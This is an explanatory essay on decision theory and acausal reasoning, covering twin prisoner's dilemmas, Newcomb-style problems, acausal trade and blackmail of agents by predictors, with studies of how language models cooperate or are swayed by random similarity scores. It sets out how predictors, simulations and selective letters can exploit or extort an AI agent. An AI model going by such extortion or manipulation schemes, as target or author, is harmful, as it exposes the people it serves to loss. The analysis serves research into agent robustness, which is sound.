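# How Reasoning About Distant Agents Can Expose an Agent to Exploitation or Manipulation

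## What does it mean to reason about distant agents?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Ordinarily, the agent compares what each act would cause and picks the one with the best results. A smaller literature deals with agents that the chooser can neither contact nor affect, such as a civilisation too far away to signal, a mind that nobody has built yet, or someone who may be only hypothetical. A distant agent can still matter to a choice if it acts on a prediction of that choice, or if it thinks so much like the chooser that the two tend to decide alike. Acausal reasoning means choosing based partly on what one's choice implies about such agents, as well as on what it causes. It may allow parties who will never meet to cooperate, but it also gives them ways to exploit one another.

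### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In the simplest case, only a wall separates the agents. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one player gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and their standard advice is to defect.

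Now suppose the other player is a near-copy whose choice matches the first player's with probability p. A player who cooperates gets 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, for an expected score of 3p. A player who defects gets 1 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an expected score of p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating has the higher expected score when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which happens when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. When p is 80%, cooperating yields 2.4 and defecting yields 1.8, but when p is 60%, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting yields 2.6.

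Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should do this calculation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that it does that act. Such an agent does this calculation and cooperates when the probability that the other player makes the same choice is above 5/7. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its choice has no effect in the other room, so it must use the same probability q that the other player cooperates when it evaluates each option. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q. Defecting is worth more for every q, so a CDT agent defects even against a perfect copy.

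*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed another rule, which is to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and faces its exact copy asks what their shared reasoning should conclude, and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, any other working calculator will too. The calculators might also both be pink, but replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other, so an FDT agent gives no weight to that kind of similarity.

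EDT agents do not make this distinction, and can act differently as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares use a stock example, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An FDT agent who likes smoking smokes. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion (some versions of EDT avoid this result). So for FDT it matters why two choices match as well as how often. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) takes an 80% match to mean that the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 if the agent's own procedure outputs "cooperate". With the payoffs above, that is enough for the agent to cooperate. The same agent defects against a CDT player, because that player does not share its procedure.

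The threshold of 5/7 also assumes that a player who fails to match does the opposite. If the other player instead mirrors one's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) told language models how similar they were to another player. Most of the models that did a calculation assumed that a player who did not match would defect, though a few assumed that it would take the opposite action.

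The same experiment shows how much the verdicts can differ in practice. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and started always cooperating at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% and tended to reason as a CDT agent would, treating the other player as beyond its control. Training can change these tendencies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), researchers set copies of Kimi K2.6 against each other and rewarded each answer by how far it beat its group's average. A cooperator can never beat that average, so defection became more common. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before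 to name CDT as the correct theory.

### Predictors and policies

A good predictor can take the place of the copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take it alone. CDT agents take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and usually leave with $1,000. EDT and FDT agents take only the opaque box and usually leave with $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor as having a "twin" of the agent in her mind. The same reasoning can therefore apply to a distant agent that doesn't resemble the chooser at all, as long as it can predict the chooser well.

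It then matters what the predictor predicts. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. An agent that sees a full box gains $1,000 by taking both, so CDT and EDT agents take both. But they rarely see a full box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that with a 99% predictor, CDT and EDT agents average about $11,000, while an agent that had bound itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full would average $990,010. An updateless agent gets the larger sum without binding itself. It chooses the policy, or plan for what to do given each possible observation, that looks best before it observes anything, and it still follows that policy afterward.

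In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov that the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and she asks for the $100. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, wrote the case as a short program. An agent that starts with $100 and has a policy of paying ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. With a policy of refusing, it ends with $100 either way. So the updateless agent pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed heads and that it will get nothing back. CDT and EDT agents refuse at this point, although the wiki entry *updateless decision theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

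Many philosophers think that the agent who pays, or who leaves a visible $1,000 behind, is making a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz's review *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the orthodox view that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though the people who irrationally take one mostly end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case that has the same structure. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the traveller really will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people think the traveller should pay once safe, yet would take both boxes. These common intuitions are inconsistent, but the case doesn't settle which one to give up.

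MacDermott and colleagues add two points that bear on distant agents in particular. The first is that an agent can be updateless without cooperating with its copies. An updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent-box case but still defects against its twin. The second concerns FDT, which combines updatelessness with a logical notion of cause. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what depends on its decision procedure. One can make a fair guess about a copy in the next room, but an argument about a civilisation one has never observed rests mostly on such a guess.

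### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same, without any contact. Suppose A and B live in regions between which nothing can travel, and each cares about certain things wherever they happen. Each can give up 1 unit of value to provide the other with 3. If both do so, each gains 2 units overall. A works out what B would want and whether B would reciprocate, and B reasons the same way about A.

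Whether A should help B depends on how much B's conduct depends on A's. Let *a* be the probability that B helps if A does, and *b* the probability that B helps if A does not. A's expected gain from helping is 3(*a* − *b*) − 1, so A should help only when *a* − *b* is more than a third. If B would help in any case, or never would, A loses 1 by helping. Doubt about B's existence makes the condition harder to meet. If B is only 50% likely to exist, *a* − *b* cannot be more than a half. A CDT agent always takes the difference to be zero, so it never trades. An agent that accepts the reasoning may be tempted to keep its own resources and still count on B's favour, but a B able to predict A can predict that too, even if A changes its mind at the last minute.

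The wiki entry *acausal trade* lists simulation and analytic prediction as ways for A to know what B would do, and adds that it may be enough to know that B is a powerful optimiser with certain goals. In analytic prediction, A infers B's conduct from general facts about B, much as an engineer can tell that a bridge will hold without building it. In simulation, A runs B's reasoning step by step. This requires far more detail and risks an infinite regress if B is also simulating A, though proofs about each other's conduct can avoid the regress. Simulation also differs from analytic prediction in that B's reasoning takes place inside A.

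An agent can also reason about a whole population without singling out any B. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from the idea that the universe is large enough to contain many other civilisations. Some of their inhabitants may decide much as humans do, and if humans take those agents' values into account, that makes it more likely that the agents do the same for human values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes this from acausal trade by mutual simulation, and sorts the agents into types according to their values and circumstances. An agent of type t then has the expected utility

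u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability it gives to any other agent's being of type t′, u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ contributes to the values of type t, and the sum runs over all types. When n is very large, what the agent achieves in its own region hardly counts. Its choice matters for what it implies about everyone of its type.

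In the favours example, each favour sets back the giver's values by 1 and advances the recipient's by 3. Suppose the population has two types, and a share q of the other agents belong to the other type. If everybody compromises, the agent's values gain 3 from each agent of the other type and lose 1 from each agent of its own type. The average gain per agent is 3q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above a quarter. The agent also has to guess q, because nobody has surveyed the population.

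### Offers and threats

Predictions can support harm as easily as favours. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* draws the ordinary distinction between a threat, which is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer, which is a proposal to make them better off if they do. A threat in this sense must also be meant to influence what the other person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" is conditional but does not seem meant to motivate anybody.

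Writers on distant agents usually use "threat" in a narrow sense, to mean a conditional plan to harm someone that would also leave the threatener worse off, and whose only purpose is to change the target's conduct. A rival who would do the harmful thing anyway, out of self-interest, is giving a warning. A threatener who would be worse off for carrying out the plan has little reason to make the threat unless the target seems likely to give in. A rough test is therefore whether the recipient does better when others expect it to refuse, as the target of a threat does, or worse, as the recipient of a good offer does.

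Saying that an agent is "worse off" requires a baseline, and with distant agents it is unclear what the baseline is. Kiener retells Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave performs some task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Two agents who have never met have no usual treatment to compare with. Treutlein faces the same difficulty in deciding what happens if no compromise forms. Each agent might pursue its own values, or each might pick the fallback that most improves its bargaining position. In the second case, the resulting compromise can be worse than if the agents had never tried to bargain.

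### Three routes to loss

An agent that reasons about distant agents can lose because those agents respond to its policy. If they help or harm it based on predictions of what it will do, its willingness to cooperate attracts agents that take its help and give nothing back, and its willingness to give in to threats attracts blackmail. Agents may also race to commit, since each can gain by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the others have done.

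The chooser can lose because others shape its beliefs. Every calculation above took some probability as given, whether p, *a* − *b* or q, and anyone who can change the chooser's estimate of it can change what the chooser does. In a small laboratory example from Kundu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when given high similarity scores, even when told in the prompt that the scores came from random coin tosses. A distant agent cannot write the prompt, but it might run so many simulations of the chooser that the chooser concludes it is probably inside one. It might also be part of a hypothesis that the chooser relies on to predict the world.

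Modelling a distant agent can itself expose the modeller to harm. Threatening someone who will never think about the threatener achieves little, so working out what a would-be extortionist wants may be what makes an agent worth extorting. An agent that simulates a hostile mind in detail takes a further risk, because it runs that mind's reasoning on its own hardware and then acts on the output.

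## How can cooperation with unseen agents turn into a loss?

An agent can lose from acausal trade even if nobody sets out to cheat it. It gives up some of what it values to promote someone else's values. Any benefit in return depends on agents it will never observe, and if it has misjudged them, it may get nothing.

### Cooperating across a large universe

The most developed proposal for such trade is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". It starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people who think alike must each answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the person answering $5. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C, but only $5 if all answer D. A player who expects the others to reason the same way should therefore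 answer C, even though D pays $5 more whatever the others do.

Oesterheld then moves the game to a universe with many civilisations. In one region, where little suffering is left, an agent cares only about reducing suffering. It can achieve 1 more unit for its own values, or create a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. In another region, an agent that cares mainly about art has a fascinating world with a lot of suffering that it could easily prevent. If both follow the rule of helping other values when this takes little away from their own, both do much better. Oesterheld explained in an invitation to comment on a draft of the paper that neither has to check that the other helped. An agent may also be helped by agents other than those it helps. X may help Y, who can do nothing for X, because doing so makes it more likely that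 other agents in a position like X's are helping X.

Researchers did some of this work at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), though according to CLR's *Overview* of the subject, it is not currently one of the group's research priorities. Treutlein turned the idea into a bargaining problem, in which agents compare a compromise with a default where they all pursue their own values. In slightly simplified notation, the compromise is worthwhile for an agent of type t if

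(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × c(t′) × g(t′, t) > L(t)

The number of agents n and the type probabilities p(t′ | t) are as before, and c(t′) is the probability that an agent of type t′ is a cooperator whose choice is correlated with one's own. L(t) is what the agent gives up in its own region, and g(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ adds to the values of type t by joining the compromise. The sum includes other agents of type t, for which g is negative because they also give something up.

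### The break-even condition

With a single possible partner, the condition is the one that A faced in the trade of favours, written for any cost and benefit. Giving is better only if

(P(they give | I give) − P(they give | I do not)) × benefit > cost

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by giving and gains 10 by receiving. Giving is then worthwhile only if the difference between the two probabilities is more than 0.1. An agent that believes the difference is 0.3 expects a net gain of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from giving. If the difference is actually 0.05, the expected value of giving is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent would do better on average by keeping its resources.

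This difference is distinct from the partner's general generosity. Giving is wasted on a partner that would give anyway. A partner that gives with probability 0.2 if the agent gives, and never otherwise, will usually give nothing back, yet giving to it has an expected gain of 1.

A merchant soon stops delivering to customers who don't pay, but an acausal trader never learns whether anyone reciprocated, so it can repeat the same mistake with everything it owns. It can still look for evidence about the correlation before it gives anything. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that agents following EDT will give up resources for such evidence if it takes few enough and could change their decision. If the agent in the example thinks correlations of 0.3 and 0.05 are equally likely, giving without checking is worth 0.75 on average. If it could find out first, it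 would give only if the correlation were 0.3 and would expect 1, so finding out is worth up to 0.25. Finnveden adds that some other kinds of evidence would predictably leave agents with very small estimates of their correlation with others.

Treating the two probabilities as facts that the agent looks up before it chooses is also a problem, because the other agent is trying to work out the same thing about it. Treutlein argues that beliefs and choices can't be fully separated here, because an agent already has to make some choices while it works out what its choices imply about others.

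### Misjudging who is out there

Agents can be very similar and still differ on the decision that matters. As Oesterheld points out, when you do something for a particular reason, you learn nothing about what agents who don't know or care about that reason will do. Someone who plays Hofstadter's game with 19 people who laugh at superrationality should not expect their answers to match his, however similar they are in other ways. An agent that uses shared design, history or intelligence to estimate how strongly its decisions correlate with those of others will therefore tend to overestimate the correlation.

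The agent and its partners also have to guess what each other wants. Suppose each side guesses right with probability g, and a wrong guess produces nothing of value. The expected benefit falls from 10 to 10g, so even with a difference of 0.3, giving is worthwhile only if g is above a third. Oesterheld suggests looking for clues in how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He adds that an agent that is very unsure what a set of values contains will be little influenced by it, which limits both the waste and the gains.

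An agent has never met any of these partners, so it must rely on the ones it can imagine, and it probably thinks first of agents like itself. Many real ones may be useless as partners because, for instance, they might not care what happens in other regions or have any way to help. Suppose suitable partners match the agent's choice perfectly and the rest don't respond to it at all. If the agent imagines that three in ten are suitable when the real share is one in twenty, it makes the same mistake as in the example above, believing 0.3 when the truth is 0.05.

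Stuart Armstrong's series of posts on acausal trade models agents as occupants of separate rooms, each of whom exists only with some probability. Agents know only general statistics about those in other rooms. The post on being unusual considers an agent with rare values. Its own existence is some evidence that its kind is fairly common, but only others of its kind have that evidence, and it can't tell anyone else that it exists. If it assumes that it is typical, it will make sacrifices for others while hardly anyone does anything for its own values.

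Rare agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humanity puts one person in charge of its resources, and that this person's way of deciding happens to be unconnected to everyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so the person can refuse to trade without changing how those agents treat humanity. A community can't plan to exploit this, because planning to appoint such a person would make the appointment less of a coincidence. Armstrong concludes that there may be no acausal trade if all agents are unusual enough and want different enough things.

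Ordinary free riding is harder to get away with if an agent's choice is correlated with the choices of others. Oesterheld gives the example of Dennis, who would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players can all make the same argument with their own names, and then everyone defects. Agents whose choices are uncorrelated with the rest don't have this problem, so they can accept help and give nothing back.

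Doubt about whether partners exist reduces the gains from trade more than proportionally. Suppose A and B each think that the other exists with probability q. After A has given B x units of help, giving more takes effort worth about x per unit. A should continue until this effort reaches q, the probability that B exists and is doing the same. A then gives q units for a total effort of q²/2 and receives q units with probability q, so its expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2. This is 1/2 if both certainly exist, but only 1/8 if q is one half, because partners are half as likely to exist and those that do exist give half as much. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". If A overestimates q by more than a factor of two, it loses on average, even if B makes the same mistake and gives just as much.

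Treutlein found a similar pattern in a model with two types of agent, when the value they produce grows with the square root of the resources they invest. The decline is slower with logarithmic returns, where the first resources spent on any set of values achieve far more than later ones. The table uses Treutlein's formulas to show what an agent expects to gain from the compromise, as a percentage of what it would have without one.

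| Chance that another agent has the other type's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns (a billion units of resources) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

A gain of 0.6% leaves almost no room for error in any of the other estimates.

### Dividing the gains

Even agents who are right about each other can lose if they have different plans. Oesterheld describes three players who know each other's tastes and can send each other cakes but can't talk. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Everyone would be better off if Player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, Player 2 with one strawberry, and Player 3 with two vanilla.

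Suppose they all aim for that result. Player 2 sends away all three vanilla cakes and needs a strawberry cake in return. Player 3 could send one directly to Player 2, or send it to Player 1, who would then pass a strawberry cake on to Player 2. If Player 3 follows the second plan while Player 1 assumes the first, Player 1 keeps both strawberry cakes and Player 2 is left with nothing.

This kind of accident is less likely between separate universes, because for many sets of values the worth of one agent's help doesn't depend on what the others do. But the agents still have to decide how much weight to give each other's values. Treutlein shows that they can get all the available gains only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, and nobody can tell the others which weights to use. Some natural choices, such as rescaling everyone's utilities to have equal variance, can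 leave an agent worse off than with no compromise.

Treutlein thinks agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. This can favour agents who contribute little. In one of his examples, three agents get 3 each if they don't cooperate, and the first two can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third does nothing for the others. The first two would do better to leave the third out, but then each has to guess whether the other has decided the same.

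An agent can also lose because others cooperate without it. In another of Treutlein's examples, a third agent gets 15 while the first two pursue separate goals. If those two pursue a shared goal instead, they each get 8 rather than 5, and the third agent's payoff drops to 5. They don't intend to harm the third agent, and it can't offer them a better deal.

### Willingness and skill in language models

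The August 2026 experiments by Kundu and colleagues give some idea of how AI systems handle these judgements. In the first part, each model made every decision ten times. Most became fully cooperative at high similarity scores, but Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. Three models cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a score but gave no number.

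The models seem to have cooperated because they expected it to benefit them. Another model classified their written reasoning and found superrational arguments in up to 96% of cases at high scores, but it almost never found concern for the players' joint welfare. If the models cooperate for their own benefit, they need to be right about their partners to get it.

In the second part of the study, which used real partners, Kundu and colleagues gave five models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. They measured similarity either by how often the models' answers agreed or by asking each model to judge another from its answers and reasoning. The models then saw the similarity score and played a prisoner's dilemma in which each earned 1 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed a lot, but they still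 judged one another to be highly similar. They nearly always defected when shown scores based on agreement, earning an average of 1.02, compared with 1.62 when the scores came from their own inflated judgements.

Overrating similarity helped the models on average, because their partners were overrating it too. But the average doesn't show which models lost out. GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every score in the first part, and a model that cooperates with a partner like that gets the worst payoff in the game.

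These results are better evidence of willingness to cooperate than of skill in predicting others, and the evidence they do give about skill is discouraging. When the prompt explained that a score came from dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

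*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, August 2025), a research note, focuses on prediction in mixed-motive settings, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a comment on someone else's experiment, Chan argued that a tendency towards superrational reasoning isn't enough for different models to cooperate at a distance. They may also need quite advanced capabilities, and without them, a model that simply expects others to reason as it does may be exploited. Chan pointed to some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. The tendency towards superrational reasoning does seem to help recent models avoid defecting against identical copies, where prediction is easy.

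### Does a small correlation suffice when partners are many?

Oesterheld accepts that correlations with most agents will be weak, but argues that this doesn't matter because there are so many agents. In Hofstadter's game with 19 others, cooperating is the better choice if it raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13%. With a million others, 0.00025% would be enough. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. If a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

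Oesterheld thinks few agents would do the opposite of what we do, because there is little evolutionary pressure to produce them. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. The members of a large group therefore can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, though they can all be strongly positively correlated.

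Oesterheld also denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward, because if the agents decide almost independently, some of them are nearly certain to cooperate. A sceptic might doubt the 1% itself, and reply that it could be the chance that decisions in distant civilisations correlate at all. In that case, either a great deal of help comes or none does, and adding more agents doesn't make help more likely.

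Free riders are a bigger problem than the reply suggests. In Oesterheld's sample calculation, every agent helps a randomly chosen cooperator, so free riders get nothing. Suppose instead that each cooperator spends 1 to provide 10 to an agent chosen at random from the whole population. If a share f of the population cooperates, each cooperator gets back 10f on average, and loses if f is below 10%. With 99.99% free riders, it gets back 0.001. A larger universe doesn't help, because it has more free riders as well as more cooperators. The agent can avoid this loss by promoting the values that cooperators hold, but it has to know what cooperators in particular want. Free riders with the same values also benefit, without the agent spending any more.

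Cooperation can also lose because an agent's choice is correlated with the choices of agents who share its values, so when it defects, they tend to produce for those values too. In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. It can produce 2 units for both sets, or 3 for its own and none for the other. With only one other agent, cooperating is worth at most 4 units and defecting 4.5 on average, even if everyone's choices match perfectly. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

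But suppose that choices match perfectly only among agents with the same values. Let d be how much one's own cooperation raises the probability that an agent with the other values cooperates. With m other agents, cooperating is better only if d is greater than 1/2 + 1/m. As m grows, this threshold approaches 1/2 rather than zero, because every agent who shares one's values and cooperates gives up something one wanted, and these losses grow with the population just as the gains do. If the correlation among agents with the same values is weaker, the threshold falls in proportion, but d must still be at least half that correlation, however many agents there are.

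A small correlation is therefore enough only if it isn't much smaller than the correlation with one's own kind. Oesterheld gives a reason to think it might not be much smaller. An agent can follow EDT, for example, whatever it values, so there is no obvious reason for correlations to be limited to near-copies. Treutlein considers the opposite possibility, that an agent may be confident that those who share its values also share its way of deciding, but doubt this of everyone else. Neither has a way to measure the two correlations.

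Treutlein also points out that there may be about as many types as agents. A larger universe would then contain more types of agent, but not more agents of any one type. If the agents all have different values, the situation may be closer to a game with only a few players, where an agent's own sacrifice still matters.

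## Which ways of deciding attract blackmail?

Free riders exploit whoever happens to help them, but a blackmailer chooses her targets by how they are likely to respond.

### A threat made only to those who will pay

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. Its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that sends the target a letter and then publishes the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are perfect.

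The program is already running by the time a CDT agent receives the letter, so the agent will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. It therefore pays, and so does an EDT agent, which also takes the letter's arrival as given and compares the same two losses. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows she can safely threaten either agent. Both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

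An FDT agent supposes that the blackmailer's prediction changes with the output of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", she starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresees this and doesn't start the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore chooses to refuse, and if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, it never has to turn down an actual threat.

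In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a version they call counterfactual blackmail, in which an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and prepares a virus that would cost both the system and the researcher at least $150 million. The system can stop the virus by wiring the researcher $100 million within a day. A CDT agent again pays, and the researcher can predict this from its code.

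An intelligent CDT agent would notice this weakness and repair it if it had the chance before anyone took its code, because the researcher would then find an agent that refuses to pay. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the agent gets this chance only after the researcher has the original code. Its decision can no longer affect what the researcher finds in that code, so a CDT agent sees the repair as committing it to lose $150 million when it could have lost $100 million. If it is certain that the researcher's copy of it would decline the repair, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being repaired. An updateless CDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail, because it also thinks that its choice has no effect on the copy's.

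In all these cases, paying stops the harm. A distant agent can't receive a payment or find out whether the target has complied, so a CDT agent would see no point in complying and be a poor target for acausal threats. An EDT agent might comply if it thought that agents who comply tend to escape the harm. So the theory that does worst against a blackmailer who sends a letter may not do worst against a distant agent.

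### When refusing costs more than paying

With a perfect predictor, refusal is free. To see what happens otherwise, let r1 be the rate at which blackmailers threaten agents that would pay, and r0 the rate at which they threaten agents that would refuse. A payer loses r1 × $1,000 on average and a refuser loses r0 × $1,000,000. Refusing is cheaper only if

r0 / r1 < demand / harm = 1/1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who threatens every payer and mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. The agent would pay at a rate of 0.11%, where refusing would cost $1,100.

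This is a demanding standard. Suppose the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, which was accurate enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A policy of paying then costs $990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, so an FDT agent pays. The accuracy needed for an FDT agent to refuse depends on how much the blackmailer demands.

| Demand as a share of the harm | Accuracy above which refusing is cheaper |
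|---|---|
| 2/3 (counterfactual blackmail) | 60% |
| 1/10 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 (mechanical blackmail) | 99.9% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Small demands are therefore the hardest to refuse. An agent that has to estimate r0 and r1 for blackmailers it has never met can't expect to get their ratio right to within one part in a thousand.

The blackmailer's own losses give refusers some protection. In mechanical blackmail, she loses $1,000,000 whenever she threatens a refuser. If half of her potential targets would pay, she makes money only if r0/r1 is below 1/1,000, which is also when refusing costs less than paying. But suppose 99% would pay, and she threatens all of them and 5% of the refusers. She averages 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $490 per potential target. Payers lose $1,000 each, and refusers lose $50,000 on average. Refusing works best when many others refuse too, because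 a blackmailer whose targets mostly pay can mistakenly threaten more refusers and still profit. She can also make more of these mistakes if carrying out a threat costs her less than it costs the target.

Some blackmailers may not try to predict whether a target will pay. Suppose one in a hundred threatens everyone, and the rest threaten only payers and never make a mistake. A refuser then loses an average of $10,000 for each blackmailer it meets, while a payer loses $1,000. Even if only one in a thousand threatens everyone, the refuser's average loss is still $1,000, so refusing has no advantage over paying.

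If the agent could tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, it could pay those who had committed to threaten everyone and refuse the others. But then the others would have a reason to commit as well. Whether the agent should also refuse the committed ones depends on why they committed, which it may be unable to tell from their letters. A blackmailer who committed because she expected committed blackmailers to get paid would not have done so if she had predicted a refusal. But refusing one who committed without considering how anyone would respond only leads her to carry out the threat.

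### Threats and hard bargains

An agent that refuses threats must also recognise them. Suppose A and B can produce 10 units of value together, and A insists on keeping 8. If B refuses, both get nothing. Compared with no deal, A is offering B 2 units, but compared with an even split, A is threatening to destroy B's 5 units to change what B does, even though A would lose its own 5 units too.

If B refuses, A may settle for an even split or walk away. An even split gives B 5, so refusing has a higher expected value than accepting 2 only if the probability that A settles is above 40%. That probability depends on what else A could do with its time and how stubborn it is, which are hard to know about an agent one has never met. B will lose worthwhile deals if it treats every hard bargain as a threat, but it will give in to threats if it treats them all as hard bargains. Partly for this reason,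 some researchers would rather give agents surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats towards something harmless.

### A letter that extracts money without a threat

EDT agents have a further weakness, which someone can exploit without threatening any harm. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. She then predicts whether the owner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. In this letter she explains that she has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true:

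- the house has no termites and the owner will pay
- the house has termites and the owner will not pay

Suppose the predictor never errs. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses only $1,000, whereas if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. CDT agents refuse because paying has no effect on termites. FDT agents also refuse, because their decision procedure influences whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

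Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and loses 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average to the predictor. Termites cost another 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, for a total of $10,990. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average. The difference is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where an AI trader assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

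Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000, because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. An EDT agent that decides after receiving the letter pays because it mistakenly conditions on a letter that was sent selectively. If it chose its policy before the letter came, it would compare an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and would refuse.

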